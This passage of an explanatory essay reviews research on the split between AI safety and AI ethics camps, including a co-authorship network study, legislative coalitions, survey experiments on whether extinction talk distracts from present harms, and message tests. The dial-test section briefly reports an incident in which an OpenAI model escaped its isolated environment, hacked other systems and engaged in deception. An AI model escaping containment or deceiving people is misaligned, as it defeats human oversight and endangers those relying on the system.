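They then scored each paper by dividing its number of safety terms by its total number of safety and ethics terms. Papers with only safety terms scored 1 and counted as pure safety, those with only ethics terms scored 0 and counted as pure ethics, and the rest were mixed. The two pure groups had 2,874 and 2,959 papers, while only 609 papers, or 9.5%, were mixed.

The network of authors is limited to the 4,564 people with at least two papers, and 83.1% of collaborations in it were between people on the same side. Among collaborations that involved a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher. The equivalent figure for ethics researchers was 68.2%. If researchers from two groups of roughly this size chose partners at random, about half of all collaborations would be within a group, so the preference for one's own side is strong.

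These percentages need some care because 51% of the authors in the network were mixed, and the headline figure has no separate category for them. For every 100 collaborations across the divide, the two smaller percentages imply about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, and 491 out of 591 is 83.1%. Roytburg and Miller must therefore have left the mixed authors out of this calculation or assigned each of them to a side. The finding that half the regular authors have used both vocabularies is less bleak than the finding, from the same data, that four-fifths of the work stays on one side. However, a safety researcher who once used an ethics keyword would count as mixed without ever having met anyone from the ethics camp.

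A chain of five or fewer co-authorship links connected 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher. Randomly shuffling the safety and ethics labels, without changing the network, raised the figure to 21.5%. The camps are therefore noticeably, but not enormously, farther apart than they would be by chance.

Roytburg and Miller put more weight on how few people connect the two camps, and conclude that contact between them is fragile. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the camps, and the best-connected 5% lay on 88.1%. But when the camp labels were shuffled, the shares were still 52.9% and 86.4%. Most of this concentration would exist whatever the authors worked on, because almost any research network depends on a few prolific people for its connections.

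The study leaves out journals and most preprints, and it measures co-authorship, not whether researchers read or cite each other's work. It compares the real network with randomly altered versions of itself, not with another pair of neighboring fields. Researchers usually write with others in their own specialty, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from hostility and how much from the ordinary division of labor. The main figures pool data from 2020 to 2025, so they cannot show whether the camps moved closer together or farther apart after Harris's speech.

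Roytburg and Miller suggest that two disagreements may keep safety and ethics researchers apart: the distraction hypothesis, and engineers' complaint that demands for justice or inclusion are too vague to build into a model. They propose tests that a model could pass only by being both hard to manipulate and fair to different groups, and conference sessions that require technical and social scientists to write together. They also propose an exchange of methods; for example, safety researchers' techniques for examining the inside of a model could help auditors find bias. They presented the work to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI and pointed out that even its call for papers tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks, although the association's name includes both.

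### Campaigning on the same side

Advocates have cooperated more readily than researchers, usually over a particular law. In 2024 the political arm of the Center for AI Safety and Encode Justice co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risk. The center had published the extinction statement, and Encode Justice was one of the groups that had thanked Harris. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA also supported the bill, although its members worried mainly about their work and likenesses. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

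In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to ban states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Groups that feared AI could cause human extinction opposed the ban, as did civil rights organizations, unions and campaigners for children's safety. The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. The opponents did not have to agree on which danger should take priority, because the ban threatened state laws on deepfakes and discrimination as well as any on the most powerful models.

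In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Its introduction mentioned fears ranging from the loss of work, freedom and dignity to human extinction. This range is close to Harris's full spectrum, and the introduction keeps the dangers distinct without using the word "existential". However, the signatories from outside the safety camp who attracted most attention were people like Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, not researchers on biased software.

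Older suspicions have persisted despite these alliances. Roytburg and Miller say both communities broadly supported the March 2023 open letter that asked for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. But Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues publicly criticized the letter at the time for ignoring harms that AI was already causing. When warnings of extinction returned to the news in September 2026, Hollywood labor groups again asked the public to focus on what was already happening.

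Each of these joint efforts had a more immediate cause than a shared vocabulary, such as the need to pass a bill or defeat a ban. The letter thanking Harris, the statement on superintelligence and the proposals by Roytburg and Miller contain no claim that the wide sense of "existential" brought anyone together. Harris's supporters had left the word out of their praise from the beginning, so it would be surprising if they had later built a coalition around it.

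## What surveys and experiments show about the two framings

Much of the dispute over the word "existential" grew out of the distraction hypothesis, which holds that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Anyone who believes this has a motive to claim the word for present harms, or at least to stop the safety camp from having sole use of it.

The complaint that fears about future AI distract from present problems predates the extinction statement of May 2023. Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo warned in 2016 that misguided fears about AI could divert resources, and experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought stories about superintelligence might distract from "the pressing issues of the day". In June 2023 a *Nature* editorial, to which *Big bang, low bar* responds, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".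 Most critics simply asserted the effect, but Blake Richards and three colleagues offered a mechanism in the magazine *Noema*. They argued that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it.

### An experiment with 10,800 people

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether such narratives distract individual readers from those harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered 69 hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterward.

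Three groups of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate risks, and the third about benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of The New York Times so that differences in tone or political slant would not affect the answers.

Participants then rated various outcomes. In the February experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked them what AI was capable of causing. They realized that this question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In June they asked all three questions.

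The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating. The last column is the p-value, adjusted because the experiments tested many hypotheses. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
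|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
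| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Under the distraction hypothesis, they should also have lowered the seven ratings for immediate harm, but six of the seven rose. Only one of those increases was statistically significant, so the headlines probably left concern about present harms roughly unchanged.

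The exception is the drop of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed statistical significance. It did not recur in June, when the sample was larger and each participant rated every statement rather than one chosen at random. But only the May experiment had British participants, so the results would fit a small distracting effect in Britain alone, where nobody has repeated the test. Hoes and Gilardi are more cautious in their text, where they report no "consistent evidence" of distraction, than in their title.

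Participants in all the groups were more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones. They thought immediate harms were much more likely, and AI more capable of causing them, but they rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally. Bostrom would find the equal impact ratings astonishing. The scale may partly explain them, because someone who rates widespread job loss nine out of ten can rate the end of the world only one point higher.

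The experiment measured only what people thought just after reading five headlines, and months of coverage might have a different effect. A person can also rate two dangers highly without having to choose between them, whereas a legislative committee that holds a hearing on one has less time for the other.

The result also doesn't settle whether talk of present harms makes people care less about extinction, and that question matters more for Harris's speech. Hoes and Gilardi included a group who read only about immediate risks, but their article is about the effect of the extinction headlines. In the University of Zurich press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'", which was also the position of Harris's staff.

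### Laws, searches and grants

Arvind Narayanan, co-author of *AI Snake Oil* and a prominent skeptic about extinction risk, welcomed the article and admitted he had been wrong to think that talk of extinction was a distraction, a view he had dropped more than a year earlier. He pointed out that such talk could distract the coalitions that influence policy even if it did not distract individuals, but he thought events since Biden's October 2023 executive order had not supported that worry either.

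Late in 2023, a writer who worked in AI governance and felt closer to the safety camp looked for signs that present harms were losing out in policy, public interest or funding. The executive order, the main American policy on AI since extinction had entered the news that spring, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. Members of Congress had also introduced bills on deepfakes and workers' rights. At the Bletchley summit, however, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. The writer gave this less weight because a meeting of governments has reason to concentrate on dangers that cross borders.

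The analysis measured public interest using Google searches from January 2022 onward. A simple statistical model estimated how searches for 14 topics and people associated with the ethics camp changed when searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much they usually vary. Ten of the 14 estimates were not clearly different from zero. In the other four, searches for Emily Bender rose by 0.4 standard deviations and those for the Algorithmic Justice League by 0.3, while searches for copyright fell by 0.3 and those for "AI ethics" by 0.1.

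These numbers are weak evidence. The model assumes that the other causes of each kind of search are unrelated to one another, which the writer admitted was not true. It also implies that interest in existential risk slightly *reduced* interest in Paul Christiano, a leading safety researcher.

The funding figures are easier to interpret. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and another $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. It gave Timnit Gebru's research institute $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. So the annual value of Ford's grants to both organizations rose after extinction became a public issue. But foundations take months to decide on a grant, and some of these decisions may have begun before the extinction statement appeared. Nobody knows how much the two organizations would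 have received without the statement.

All of this evidence also comes from 2023, well before the American and British AI institutes dropped discrimination from their work. They did not drop it to focus on extinction instead.

The writer ended by doubting that the question deserved so much argument. If the risk of extinction is negligible, any public attention it gets is wasted, even if that attention would not otherwise have gone to biased software. If the risk is substantial, calling it a distraction makes little sense. People who disagree about the size of the risk will therefore keep disagreeing about whether it is a distraction, whatever the search data show.

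### Which message moves people to act

Campaigners want to know what gets people to sign a petition or call their representative. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on this question in October 2025. They work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they want the public to demand regulation of AI.

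They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from giving everything a high mark. A message scores well if people often pick it as the most compelling and rarely as the least.

Averaged by theme, the messages ranked as follows:

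1. Jobs
2. Children
3. Weapons of mass destruction
4. Inequality and mental health, which people tended to pick as least compelling
5. Existential risk, with the lowest score of all

One message lowered the mental health theme's score. It said AI had been "a good therapist" until it made the speaker doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme averages zero, meaning that people chose the other two as best about as often as worst. Because each theme rested on only three messages, such a large effect from one of them is a reason for caution about every theme's score. Trippenbach and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they call existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics". By their own account, it came second to last in some groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

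Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result with three findings from psychology: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage more easily with things they can relate to themselves. These explanations are plausible, but as the researchers acknowledge, nobody has shown directly that the explanations apply to AI.

The test's results support the strategy its designers recommend, so they are not neutral. But they also think the danger of extinction is real and had no reason to want it to come last in the test. They hope anger about chatbots and children will produce laws on testing, independent audits and liability that also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They concede that such campaigns could lead to nothing more than parental controls.

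None of Harris's four examples was a theme in the test, and she left out jobs and children, the two themes that did best. The results therefore don't show that she had found the most effective message. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that stories of AI bias may seem abstract to most people, much as extinction does.

A British trial reached a similar result about extinction but a different one about jobs. In *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a technology founder describes a randomized experiment that the research group Social Change Lab ran in March 2026 with 3,467 adults. Participants read about different AI harms, and the researchers measured their willingness to act. On the resulting index, job loss scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, relative to 100 for environmental harm. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for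 AI regulation, and anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

Social Change Lab's director set out the purpose of this research in a funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. According to the proposal, polls show wide support for regulating AI, but few people join campaigns for it. That gap may explain why jobs did worse in Britain than opinion polls would suggest. In King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), seven in ten people in the UK worry about AI's economic effects, and six in ten expect it to eliminate more jobs than it creates. Trippenbach and colleagues noticed something similar in their focus groups, where people who feared for their jobs often thought it was up to them to retrain.

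Another experiment is closer to what Harris did, because it compared individual victims with statistics. Tabi Ward led the study as her honours thesis, and *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* summarizes it. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each received one story. The subjects included biased facial recognition and deepfakes, both of which Harris also raised. For each subject, one version followed a single victim and the other described the scale of the problem in numbers.

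*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports that every story raised concern. The most compelling one was about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, and was the only one about a hypothetical future. So a story about one person can make people worry about a mass-casualty weapon as well as about a wrongful arrest. Harris told such stories only about present harms and described bioweapons in terms of "millions", which may have made the larger danger seem more remote than necessary.

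### Present harms first, then catastrophe

Campaigners can also use both framings, one after the other. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, in July and August 2026, with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to show their reactions. The script they heard began with jobs, data centers, harm to children and privacy, then moved to catastrophic risks and ended with proposals for regulation.

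In July, Engagious used a script that gave warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives did not. Before the August round, news broke of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its isolated environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the incident, and people in both groups began to find the future dangers plausible. Many had not heard of the incident and were horrified.

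The researchers had expected present harms to give them enough credibility to introduce catastrophic ones, but this didn't work without a real example. Their conclusion is reasonable, though they also changed other parts of the script between rounds, and focus groups are too small and informal to show how the wider public would react. Participants supported the proposed regulations whether or not they feared a catastrophe.

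Harris used the opposite order in London, starting with threats to humanity and then turning to the patient. The Engagious script kept the two kinds of danger separate and explained how one might lead to the other. Its success did not depend on calling lost jobs existential.

### An hour on extinction at Harvard

People can still find the case for extinction risk persuasive if they hear it at length. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

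About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed matching surveys before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by only one. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 gave the same answer both times.

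The effect depended on how much people already knew about the subject. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Two people are too few to support any conclusion about experts, but across the whole audience, people were less persuaded the more familiar they were with the subject.

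This audience was not typical of the public. Its members had chosen to attend a talk about the risk of human extinction, and even before it began, 93% agreed with the 2023 extinction statement, compared with 70% of American voters in a July 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The median AI researcher in a 2023 survey put the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment at 5%. Attendees may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, who was one of the audience survey's two authors. No comparison group heard a different talk.

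Wilson, who wants to spread information about superintelligence, found a comparable effect in a pilot study with a much shorter text. After reading a three-minute article on superintelligence, 52% of participants said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks.

These findings don't contradict the message test, because an argument can persuade a lecture audience and still do badly as a slogan. Trippenbach and colleagues asked which of several short messages was most compelling, while Kestin and Soares measured whether an hour of argument changed the minds of people who had chosen to listen.

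### How many people think of AI as an extinction risk

Awareness of the risk of human extinction from AI is low but growing. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, has asked Americans to name the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century, without mentioning AI. Otto reports that 7% named AI or something similar in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey. Each survey had only 300 respondents, and Otto calls the method rough because some people did not take the questions seriously. The rise from 7% to 24% is much too large to be chance, though the rise from 12% to 15% could easily be.

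Rethink Priorities (2024) put a similar question to about 1,500 British adults in the summer of 2024. AI was named by 9%, about the same share as named natural disasters, while 58% named climate change and 42% named nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction.

People express far more concern when a pollster raises the subject. In Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 59% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 26% disagreed. People can agree with that statement without having thought about the issue before, so the unprompted figures are a better guide to what was on their minds.

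The trend in concern is less clear than the trend in awareness. According to the founder who described the British trial, the Seismic Foundation found that concern about losing control of AI had fallen from 67% to 36% in two years. But Trippenbach and colleagues, who used the same Seismic survey, describe that concern as steady at around 60%. They also found that Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the statement appeared in May 2023 but changed little around the Bletchley summit and Harris's speech that November.

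### What the public takes "existential" to mean

There appears to be no published study of how ordinary people understand "existential" when someone applies it to AI, or of whether calling a present harm existential makes people care more about it. Hoes and Gilardi's participants read about immediate risks or existential ones, but not about immediate risks that a politician had called existential. In the Harvard survey, Kestin and Soares spelled out the outcome they meant, and when they used the phrase "existential risk" they added "to humanity".

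When Hoes and Gilardi analyzed which ratings tended to go together, they found that existential and immediate risks formed two separate clusters. People therefore seem able to distinguish the dangers when a survey describes them. It is unclear whether they would still do so after hearing the same adjective used for both.

Manifund's funding proposal *Experiments to test EA longtermist framings and branding* included plans to compare reactions to "existential risk" and other terms, and to look for systematic misunderstandings. Early pilot studies of such terms found that people liked the idea of reducing "global catastrophic risk" and were less enthusiastic about "longtermism", but these results don't show whether people understood the terms.

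Even specialists use "existential" inconsistently. In discussing the extinction statement, Rethink Priorities worried that people might take the statement to mean only that AI would cause "less existential problems, such as job loss", although in the strict sense a problem is either existential or not. If researchers who study the subject slip into using the word to mean "serious", many of Harris's listeners probably understood it that way too. Dictionary lookups surged when she applied the word to climate change in 2020, which also suggests that many people weren't sure what it meant.

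A simple experiment could test this. One group would read Harris's account of the senior and his health plan, ending with "is that not existential for him?", and another would read the same account without the question. Both would then say how much the case mattered, how worried they were about human extinction, and what they thought an "existential threat" was. If the first group worried less about extinction than the second, that would support the safety camp's fear that the broad sense of the word blurs an important distinction. If the first group cared more about the patient, that would suggest Harris gained something by using the word.
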